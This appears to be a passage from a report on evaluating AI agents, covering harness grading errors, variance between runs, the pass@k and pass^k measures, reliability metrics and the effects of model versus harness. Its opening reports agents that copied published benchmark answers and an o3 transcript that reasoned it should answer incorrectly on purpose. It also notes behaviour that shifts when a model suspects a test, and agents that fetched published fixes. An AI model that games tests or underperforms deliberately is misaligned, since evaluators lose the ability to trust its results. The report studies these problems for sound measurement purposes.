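Some agents' visible reasoning refers to the test itself. Kirgis and colleagues describe web-browsing agents that came across the test's published questions and answers, remarked that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems", and copied the answers. They also cite transcripts of o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In one, the model reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions, so "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly.

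A score can still be valid when the agent suspects it is being tested. An agent that guesses the airline is simulated and then changes the flight correctly has still shown that it can change a flight. A failure is weaker evidence of inability if the model had a reason to hold back. The problem is more serious for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent resists a customer who presses for a forbidden refund, because a model that expects to be graded may behave better than it would in real use. Finding out whether suspicion changed the score requires comparing trials that differ only in how much they look like a test. Counting the transcripts that mention a test is not enough, because a model may mention a test without acting any differently. It may also be influenced by suspicion it never mentions, since a model need not write down everything that affects its answer.

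### Errors in the software that runs the test

The evaluation harness can also misapply a sound grading rule. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recomputed published results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and τ²-bench in November without running any agent. Liu found four errors, and each had produced a believable number.

**Ungraded trials.** The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two harnesses, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. The general-purpose harness scored 13 points lower on the 41 tasks whose solution involves the database, but many of its trials were never graded. τ-bench grades a trial only when the conversation formally ends, either because the agent hands the customer to a human or because the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general-purpose harness often sent one closing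 message and quit, so no stop signal followed, the grader never ran, and the leaderboard recorded the trial as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of the trials in the specialized harness and 51% of those in the general-purpose one.

Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in a copy of the environment and applied τ-bench's own rule. The score in the general-purpose harness rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that pass whenever the database is unchanged, so it is partly due to the weakness that lets an idle agent pass. However, in 23 of the ungraded trials, the agent had made the change that the task required. GPT-5's puzzling score of 30.0%, below that of the older GPT-4o, came from this harness. On the 41 tasks, grading every trial raises GPT-5's score from 34% to 43%, one point below its result in the specialized harness. Seven of the nine models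 still do slightly worse in the general-purpose harness, but with only one or two runs per model, the smallest of these gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. Liu proposes that leaderboards print the share of trials graded beside every score.

**Costs counted twice.** The logging software recorded many model calls twice, once for an outer function and once for the request inside it, and the leaderboard added both. Reported usage was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46, so the error changed how agents compared on cost. The leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page listed one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, but the run had cost $74.99. The proposed check is to add up only the outermost calls and print the ratio of the original total to this one. A ratio of exactly two would indicate double counting.

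**The grader's actions in the agent's record.** τ-bench's grader works out the correct final database by carrying out the reference solution in the same environment that the agent used. The environment adds the grader's actions to the list of the agent's actions, and the leaderboard saved the whole list as the agent's own. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools at all, yet the record showed a complete correct solution. Anyone who studied these records or trained a model on them would have been working partly from the reference solution. Liu recommends labeling every action with its source: the agent, the simulated customer or the grader.

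τ²-bench has a command that regrades old trials with newer code. Some of its phone-support trials use a solo mode, with no simulated customer. The command recognized this mode by looking for one agent name, so it missed four files from a closely related agent with a different name. For these files, it rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to one of those tools failed. The command printed warnings but no error. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 99% to 17%. Liu proposes that the command stop once too many replayed calls give a different result from the original.

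### Whether maintenance is enough

Maintainers can repair software faults as people find them. Liu reported the first three errors to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on September 3, 2026, and within five weeks its maintainers had reproduced all of them and posted warnings. The archived numbers have not changed, though, and a warning on a web page does not reach someone who copied a score last year. Liu therefore suggests including a list of known errors in each archive. τ²-bench's maintainers had not replied by November 3, and a volunteer's fix for the misread mode was still pending. Liu's audit also needed correcting, because its first version overlooked 73 graded trials.

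Terminal-Bench shows what repairing a benchmark can achieve and why repairs have to continue. People and language models had reviewed version 2.0 before its release, and testers had tried to cheat it. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks, and Buchanan and colleagues then found that 28 of the 89 tasks needed repair. In 57% of the 28, the tests did not match the instructions. For example, one test required a database file to stay identical to the last byte, which the instructions had not mentioned. In 43%, a software package, website or other outside resource had changed since release, which no earlier review could have caught. The repairs raised most scores but changed the ranking little, so version 2.0 had ranked the agents fairly well but, for most agents, had understated how many such tasks they could do.

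Better checks before release can prevent some of this work. *Screen2Bench* (2026) describes how to build computer-use tasks from screen recordings and test each grader on a correct result and on deliberately wrong ones. When Claude Opus 5.5 built tasks this way, 3 of 40 failed the test. With a baseline method, 40 of 46 failed, mostly because their graders accepted wrong results. For *AGIBenchmark*, four reviewers wrote unusual but legitimate solutions to find graders that were too strict, and looked for shortcuts to find graders that were too lenient.

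Repairs depend on someone noticing the fault, and developers have more reason to report an error that wrongly fails their agent than one that wrongly passes it. A correct repair also makes old and new scores hard to compare. When the maintainers of τ²-bench fixed the grading of its banking tasks, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth without any new trials. The maintainers announced that fix and published the scores before and after it, but they gave no such warning when they changed the criteria for 14 airline tasks. Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old trials, and 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, which reversed the order of two models.

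## Repeated runs and reliability

Regrading a trial can change its verdict, and so can rerunning it with the same agent, task and grader. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at two settings. With nothing changed between runs, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

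A steady average score can hide much larger changes on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. The model's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100, but 16 of the cases passed in some runs and failed in others. Of the rest, 15 passed every time and one failed every time.

### Why identical runs diverge

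The software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

In practice the probabilities shift slightly between runs, because computers round as they add, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider's server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains this effect, drawing on work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny shift is enough to reverse their ranking. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a controlled example in which the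 model Qwen3-8B ran one prompt by itself and then in four different batches, always at temperature zero. In a batch of eight the text changed at token 58, while the other three batches reproduced the original. The example covers only one prompt, so it doesn't measure how often such changes happen.

An agent builds on what it has already written, so a small difference between runs can change the outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero on a problem in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the agent in one run planned to search for a particular class, while the agent in the other planned to check the source code. The first agent searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

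Setting the temperature to zero delayed the divergence between runs but did not prevent it. For one agent, the median point at which two runs first differed moved from token 5 to token 56. Its scores did not become more consistent, and its pass rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. The environment also adds variation, because web pages change and τ-bench uses another language model to simulate the customer.

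### pass@k and pass^k

Let $p$ be an agent's chance of passing a particular task. In $k$ independent trials, the chance of at least one pass is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the chance that all $k$ pass is $p^k$. Averaging these chances over a benchmark's tasks gives pass@k and pass^k, respectively. Pass@k comes from tests of code generation, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. At $k=1$ both equal the pass rate.

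Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 7.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines outcome consistency as the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over the tasks, where $p$ is the agent's probability of success on a task. The score is 1 if each task has the same outcome on every run and 0 if the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task.

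An airline would probably prefer agent A, because it could learn which errands the agent handles and send the rest to staff. Agent B is better when failed attempts do little harm and someone can recognize a successful one. Anthropic likewise recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time.

Testers don't know $p$ and have to estimate both measures from a limited number of trials. Suppose an agent passes $c$ of $n$ trials on a task, and we pick $k$ of those trials at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible picks, of which $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only failures and $\binom{c}{k}$ only passes. The estimates for that task are therefore

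$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With three passes in five trials, pass@2 is 90% and pass^2 is 30%. Squaring the observed rate of 3/5 would give 36% for pass^2. That method overestimates pass^2 on average, because squaring a noisy estimate biases the result upward.

A worse shortcut is to raise the whole benchmark's pass rate to the power $k$. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time. This calculation is correct for a single task, or for a benchmark whose tasks are all equally hard for the agent. If difficulty varies, the true pass^k is higher than the calculation gives. For agent A, the shortcut gives a pass^5 of 7.8% instead of 60%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured an average pass rate of 63.5% for the model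 Devstral-2 in one harness. The shortcut would give a pass^5 of about 10%, but the measured pass^5 was 49.1% and pass@5 was 76.2%, so this agent was more like A than B. For Kimi-K3 on E-Bench, the shortcut gives a pass^3 of 40%, but the measured value was 58.82%.

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the results on flights the agents never saw. Keeping the best of three attempts, chosen with separate data, reliably gave a better program than a single attempt. However, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Anyone choosing the best attempt would first have to reject those that broke the rules.

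### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent's pass rate leaves out much of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated trials of a task end the same way |
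| Consistency | Action mix | Whether trials use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether trials take their actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Pass rate when tools sometimes fail, relative to normal |
| Robustness | Environment | Pass rate when data formats and tool names change, relative to normal |
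| Robustness | Prompt | Pass rate on paraphrased instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual pass rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close confidence is to the result on each task |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
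| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Outcome consistency on a task is 1 minus the variance of the pass-or-fail result divided by the maximum possible variance. If $\hat p$ is the observed pass rate on the task, the variance is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ and its maximum is 1/4, so outcome consistency equals $(2\hat p-1)^2$.

With few trials, this measure tends to be too high because an erratic agent will, by luck, get the same result on every trial of some tasks. Over five trials per task, agent B would score about 0.23 on average, although its true value is 0.04.

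To compare the order of actions in two trials, Rabanser and colleagues count the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. They divide by the length of the longer sequence and subtract the average from 1. Each robustness metric is a ratio of pass rates, capped at 1:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{normal}}},\,1\right).$$

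For calibration, they sort $N$ results into groups by stated confidence. In group $b$, with $n_b$ results, they compare the average confidence $\bar c_b$ with the pass rate $\bar y_b$. The Brier score instead compares the confidence $c_i$ on each of the $T$ tasks with its result $y_i$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

$$P_{\text{cal}}=1-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b-\bar c_b\rvert, \qquad P_{\text{Brier}}=1-\frac{(c_1-y_1)^2+\dots+(c_T-y_T)^2}{T}.$$

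Discrimination is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Safety has its own score, $1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$, which is one minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

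### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults, five times each. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers used GPT-4o to check the transcripts for safety violations, such as failing to check a customer's identity.

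For the prompt test, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, fragments and abbreviations such as "pls". For the environment test, the researchers renamed fields and changed formats, so that a departure time of "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM".

In the fault test, a program between the agent and its tools triggered a fault in 20% of calls, usually a timeout, server error, rate limit or network failure. According to the published pseudocode, the program then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in about 2% of calls ($0.2\times0.7\times0.5\times0.3$). The test was therefore much milder than one in which the agent sees 20% of its calls fail.

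Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while pass rates rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Even the newest models often passed a task on one trial and failed it on another. Across trials, they tended to take the same kinds of action in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task.

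Most agents handled faults and changed formats well, though the fault result is weak evidence of how they would perform during serious outages. They had more trouble with paraphrases, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to an entirely different web search. τ-bench offers fewer valid actions, which limits the effect of rewording.

Newer models, especially Claude models, were much better calibrated. Their ability to tell successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. An agent that passes 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which results to check. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Park et al., 2026) found a similar weakness on τ²-bench, where the discrimination scores for confidence stated by GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 ranged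 from 0.52 to 0.69.

Newer models also broke fewer safety rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

These results come from one harness per benchmark, and another harness could change a model's reliability profile. The safety scores depend on an LLM judge, which can make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues add that testing at temperature zero may overstate the consistency of agents that perform best at a higher setting. More consistency also isn't always better, since a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well but be of little use.

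### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that raising the pass rate is enough to make an agent reliable only if the rate reaches 100%. An agent that passes every task is automatically consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence. Below 100%, two agents with the same pass rate can differ as much as A and B do, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

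Under the formula for outcome consistency, the range of possible true values narrows quickly as the average pass rate rises. At a pass rate of 60%, the value can lie anywhere from 0.04 to 1. At 90% it can't be below 0.64, and at 99% it can't be below 0.96. The objection is therefore fairly strong for outcome consistency on tasks that agents have nearly mastered, and some of any improvement in that metric reflects a higher pass rate. The objection is much weaker for the other dimensions. An agent with a 99% pass rate on the original wording could still do far worse when a customer phrases the request differently, and the remaining 1% of runs could cause serious harm.

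### Error bars for a score

A benchmark's tasks are usually a sample of the work its users care about. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as random draws from a much larger set of possible tasks. With $n$ independent tasks and $K$ trials of each, the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}}.$$

Here $x$ is the agent's chance of passing a task, so $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ measures how much that chance differs between tasks. The term $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average variance between trials of the same task. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score.

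More trials reduce only the second term. With one trial on each of ten tasks, agents A and B both have a standard error of 15.5 points. Five trials per task cut B's to 6.9 points but leave A's at 15.5, because A gets the same result on a task every time. Treating the 50 trials as independent observations would give 6.9 points for both agents, which is too low for A. For this reason, *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) takes the task as its unit of analysis, although it ran each of its 15 tasks five times.

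The right error bar also depends on whether the score is meant to describe only these ten tasks or similar tasks too. If only these ten matter, A's score of 60% has no error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that error bars based only on reruns apply to this narrower case. They leave out the chance that another equally good set of tasks would have given a different score.

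Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the error. Miller notes that at temperature zero, a model that slightly favors one answer to a true-or-false question will give that answer every time. This can reduce the variation between trials but increase the variation between tasks, which running more trials can't reduce.

Results on tasks that share a source, such as several bugs from one codebase, may also be correlated. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. The correction is unreliable when a benchmark draws on only 2 to 10 sources, according to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026). Not every benchmark has such correlations. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on programming inside a game engine, found almost none between tasks set in the same game world.

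Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formulas understate uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. If an agent passed all 26 airline tasks in the reliability study every time, these formulas would give a standard error of zero, even though the agent might fail a 27th. At a pass rate of 80%, the standard error on 26 tasks could be as high as 7.8 percentage points.

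### How many trials a comparison needs

Two agents are easier to compare if they attempt the same tasks. Testers can then take the difference between the agents on each task and calculate the standard error of those differences. The variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

If two agents struggle with the same tasks, their scores have a positive covariance, which makes the standard error of the difference between them smaller in a paired comparison. With 84 tasks and 16 trials of each, *OpenGameEval* could usually detect a difference of 9.2 points between two models by pairing the tasks, compared with 18.3 points without pairing. Two agents whose separate error bars overlap may therefore still differ clearly in a paired test.

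Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference $\delta$ that a paired test will usually detect:

$$\delta=(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}.$$

The first factor is about 2.8 for the common standard of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The term $\omega^2$ is the variance, across tasks, of the true gap between the agents. The other two terms are the agents' variances between trials, divided by the number of trials each agent gets per task. In Miller's example with 198 tasks, going from one trial per task to ten lowers $\delta$ from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited trials would lower it only to about 6.6, and reducing it further would require more tasks.

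Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many full runs of SWE-bench Verified each agent needs, given the typical variation they saw. Detecting a 5-point improvement takes two runs per agent, a 2-point improvement takes nine, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. They treated the 500 tasks as fixed, so this many runs can show which agent is better on those tasks but not on similar ones.

A team that cares about one task of its own may need even more runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six harness-model pairs 52 times each on the flight-delay task. The typical variation between identical runs was larger than the whole spread between the six averages. When two pairs were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Distinguishing the harnesses reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

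## Separating the model's contribution from the harness's

Reruns can show that one agent really scores higher than another, but not whether the model or the harness is responsible. To find that out, testers have to hold one fixed while changing the other. If $B(M,H)$ is the score of model $M$ in harness $H$ on a given set of tasks, then a leaderboard that lets each developer pick a harness compares $B(M_1,H_1)$ with $B(M_2,H_2)$. Readers tend to credit the whole difference to the models.

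### Splitting the variance of a score

Suppose testers run every model in every harness. The variance of the scores in the resulting grid splits exactly into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(B)=V_M+V_H+V_{MH}.$$

$V_M$ is the variance of the models' average scores, each taken over all the harnesses. $V_H$ is the variance of the harnesses' average scores, each taken over all the models. The rest, $V_{MH}$, is the interaction, which arises when a harness suits some models better than others. In a single cell of the grid, the interaction is the gap between the actual score and the one that the averages predict:

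$$I(M,H)=B(M,H)-(\bar B_M+\bar B_H-\bar B).$$

Here $\bar B_M$ is the model's average, $\bar B_H$ the harness's average and $\bar B$ the average of the whole grid. $V_{MH}$ is the mean of $I^2$ over the cells. If there is no interaction, switching harnesses changes every model's score by the same number of points, and the models rank in the same order in every harness. Testers need several runs per cell to separate out the variation between reruns, which otherwise inflates the other three parts.

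*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* summarizes a grid with two slightly different quantities. Harness variance, $HV(M)$, is the variance of one model's scores across the harnesses, and model variance, $MV(H)$, is the variance of one harness's scores across the models. Wang and colleagues prove that the average of each contains the whole interaction:

$$\overline{HV}=V_H+V_{MH},\qquad \overline{MV}=V_M+V_{MH}.$$

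Which average is larger therefore depends only on $V_H$ and $V_M$, and a large interaction pulls the ratio between them toward one.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* accepts two designs as valid for comparing models. Testers can put every model in the same harness, which gives a clean ranking but only for that harness. Or they can run a grid of at least two models and two harnesses while keeping the tasks, environment, grader, model settings and stopping rules constant. A grid shows how models and harnesses interact, but the amount of testing grows quickly, since seven harnesses and ten models make 70 combinations.

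### Three close models in three harnesses

The same paper, from May 2026, argues that among models of comparable ability, the harness often matters at least as much as the model on long tasks. The harness controls which context and error messages reach the model, so a small change to it can affect every later step.

To test this, the researchers ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three harnesses. The minimal harness keeps the whole history, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool. The improved harness summarizes older steps, offers fewer tools and retries after some failures. The full harness also makes the model check its work at each step, looks for loops and can return to an earlier checkpoint. The table gives the average pass rate over the two runs.

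| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5% | 59.0% | 56.5% | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5% | 60.5% | 65.5% | 4.22 |
| Harness variance | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

The variance across harnesses averages 18.48 squared points and the variance across models 2.37, a ratio of 7.8 to 1. Splitting the total variance into components gives about 16.7 for the harness, 0.6 for the model and 1.8 for their interaction. Changing the harness also changes the order of the models, with two models swapping places in six of the nine combinations of a model pair and a harness pair.

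The ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. They picked the models for their nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and designed the harnesses to be different. A weaker fourth model would have raised the model variance, while three mature commercial harnesses might have lowered the harness variance. The claim covers only comparable models, so the small model variance is partly a result of how the researchers selected them. The paper says that the field has no agreed way to decide which models are comparable or how different two harnesses are.

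The six reversals are weaker evidence than they may seem. Each cell has 200 trials, so half a point is a single trial. GLM-5.1 leads Kimi K2.6 by half a point in the minimal harness, and Kimi K2.6 leads GPT-5.4 by half a point in the improved one. Three of the reversals depend on one or the other of these gaps, and both pairs of models were tied in the first run. The other three happen because GLM-5.1 moves into first place in the full harness. They involve gaps of 2 to 5 points, which are still small for 100 tasks.

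The two runs in each cell also agree more closely than expected. They never differ by more than one point, whereas the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified implies that two runs on 100 tasks would differ by about two to five points on average.

The gain from the minimal to the full harness is harder to dismiss, because it is 8.5 to 13 points for every model. The grid is good evidence that context management, retries and checks together help these models, but it doesn't measure how much a user would gain by switching from one finished product to another.

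### Ten models in seven products

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, compared seven existing harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Hermes, Goose and Nanobot. Their tasks resemble office and software work, and each has three to seven parts, called modules. The score for task $i$ is

$$Q_i=g_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_{ij},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if module $j$ passes all its checks and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1. The safety gate $g_i$ is 0 if the agent tampered with a protected resource, disclosed sensitive data or took a prohibited action, and 1 otherwise. In one task, an agent that cleans a set of sales data correctly but gets the report wrong loses the report's weight of 0.21 and scores 0.79. If it had also altered a protected file, it would score zero.

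Ten models attempted 274 general tasks in each of seven harnesses. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. Six of the seven harnesses were best for at least one model.

Qwen3.8-27B in Goose shows a clear interaction between model and harness. From the averages for each, we would expect a score of about 50, but the actual score was about 24 points lower. This was partly because the model kept calling a file-reading tool that OpenCode has and Goose lacks, while other models opened the files through Goose's command line. In one task, the model found another way to read what it needed but still left six required files unwritten.

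Yao, Tan and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance contributes to all of these gaps. They also checked whether a model's best harness on some tasks would help on others. Choosing a harness for each model, instead of one for all models, raised the share of new tasks with full credit by about 2.6 points but changed the mean score by no more than 0.14 points. A team that already uses one good harness for everything would therefore gain almost nothing in mean score by choosing a separate one for each model.

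The relative contributions of the model and the harness again depend on which models are in the grid. For all ten models, the published scores give an average model variance of 47 squared points and harness variance of 26. Without Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, the two models the researchers ran on their own machines, these averages fall to 4.5 and 4.3.

### Two studies of command-line work

Two studies presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 appear to disagree about how much the harness matters. *How good is your harness?* (2026) statistically separates the harness's effect from the model's on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It finds that picking the best harness helps about as much as picking the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others. Guo and colleagues examined the same benchmark's leaderboard and also found large gaps between harnesses,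 but concluded that agents still need a strong model.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench Pro. A model's pass rates in different harnesses were only 0 to 8 points apart, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 18 points for the largest gap. But changing the model within a harness also moved the pass rate by only 4 to 10 points, so the two studies agree fairly well on the relative importance of model and harness. Vats and Golev also gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), which removed one of their usual differences.

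### Why the answers differ

Most of these comparisons don't measure how much scores vary when the same model is rerun in the same harness. Liu and Han measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026). They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single command-line tool, and reran every model unchanged in at least one harness. They cut off web access because the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their early trials.

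On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as rerunning the same agent. Changing the model altered 26%. On 445 other tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models (90% confidence interval −0.9 to 1.2).

A single run could easily have given a different impression. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another on the 445 tasks in the first run. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, which would have been a statistically significant difference on its own. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

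The same reasoning applies to Harness-Bench. If reruns changed 13% of its outcomes, and tasks either passed or failed, the score from one run of 274 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The best and worst of seven identical harnesses would be about four points apart by chance. This estimate is rough because Harness-Bench gives partial credit, but it suggests that noise could account for much of a 5-point gap and very little of a 39-point one.

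METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found little difference between mature harnesses. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's default harness in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat the default in 14.5% of the samples for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

**Limits on time and length.** A harness can have a large effect on scores when the agent reaches a limit on time or response length. Buchanan and colleagues found that switching from Codex to a harness called Terminus 2, with the same OpenAI model, lowered the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the agent had been running out of time on tasks it could do. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 tasks. When a response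 reached the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode trials that ended this way failed. Raising OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks increased its passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is consistent with the limit having caused some of the failures, but the increase could still be chance.

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and reruns for 18%. In nine of ten comparisons on two of the four kinds of task, the harnesses differed more in how often they produced an answer than in their scores on the questions that all of them answered. The ratio of harness variance to model variance also depended on which models were included. On questions about long patient histories,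 it was 0.64 for all five models and 1.45 for the three that the researchers treated as their main ones.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a preregistered study, found a 28-point gap between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA Level 2. But the two harnesses with an explicit planning step had a search tool, while the baseline had a web browser, so the tools may explain some of the gap. The 28-point figure also excludes trials lost to a software fault, and the gap falls to 14 points if those trials count as failures. How testers connect a harness to a benchmark can matter even more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

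The evidence suggests that well-built harnesses usually give similar pass rates on coding tasks when the agent has enough time. Large gaps tend to appear when a harness lacks basic functions, or when a particular model and harness fail to work together. The studies with the largest gaps included more of these cases. Small effects remain possible, since Liu and Han estimate that even with 445 tasks, a comparison of two harnesses using the same model can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more.

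### Tokens and cost

Harnesses with similar pass rates can still differ in how many tokens they use. In Vats and Golev's tests with Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as Goose, which used 28,000. Both figures include the tokens spent on failed trials.

The true difference is probably much smaller. Goose's reported total is only about 500 to 750 tokens per turn. Each turn normally resends the instructions, tool descriptions and history to the model, so Goose's counter probably left out much of the input. In Harness-Bench, OpenCode used at most 3.7 times as many tokens as Goose on the general tasks, and with two models it used fewer. Vats and Golev counted tokens the same way for OpenCode and their third harness, OpenHands-SDK, and those two totals differed by less than a factor of two.

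Liu and Han calculated costs from each trial's own tokens at one price list per model. The most expensive harness cost anywhere from under 10% more than the cheapest to about four times as much, depending on the model. They trace the differences to three things:

- The system prompt and tool descriptions that the harness sends at every step come to 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.
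- Some harnesses keep more of the history than others. Claude Code, for example, also keeps the model's reasoning.
- The same model may take more steps in one harness than in another.

A harness that sends little at each step can still use the most tokens in total. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and it used the most tokens of the three harnesses because its history kept growing.

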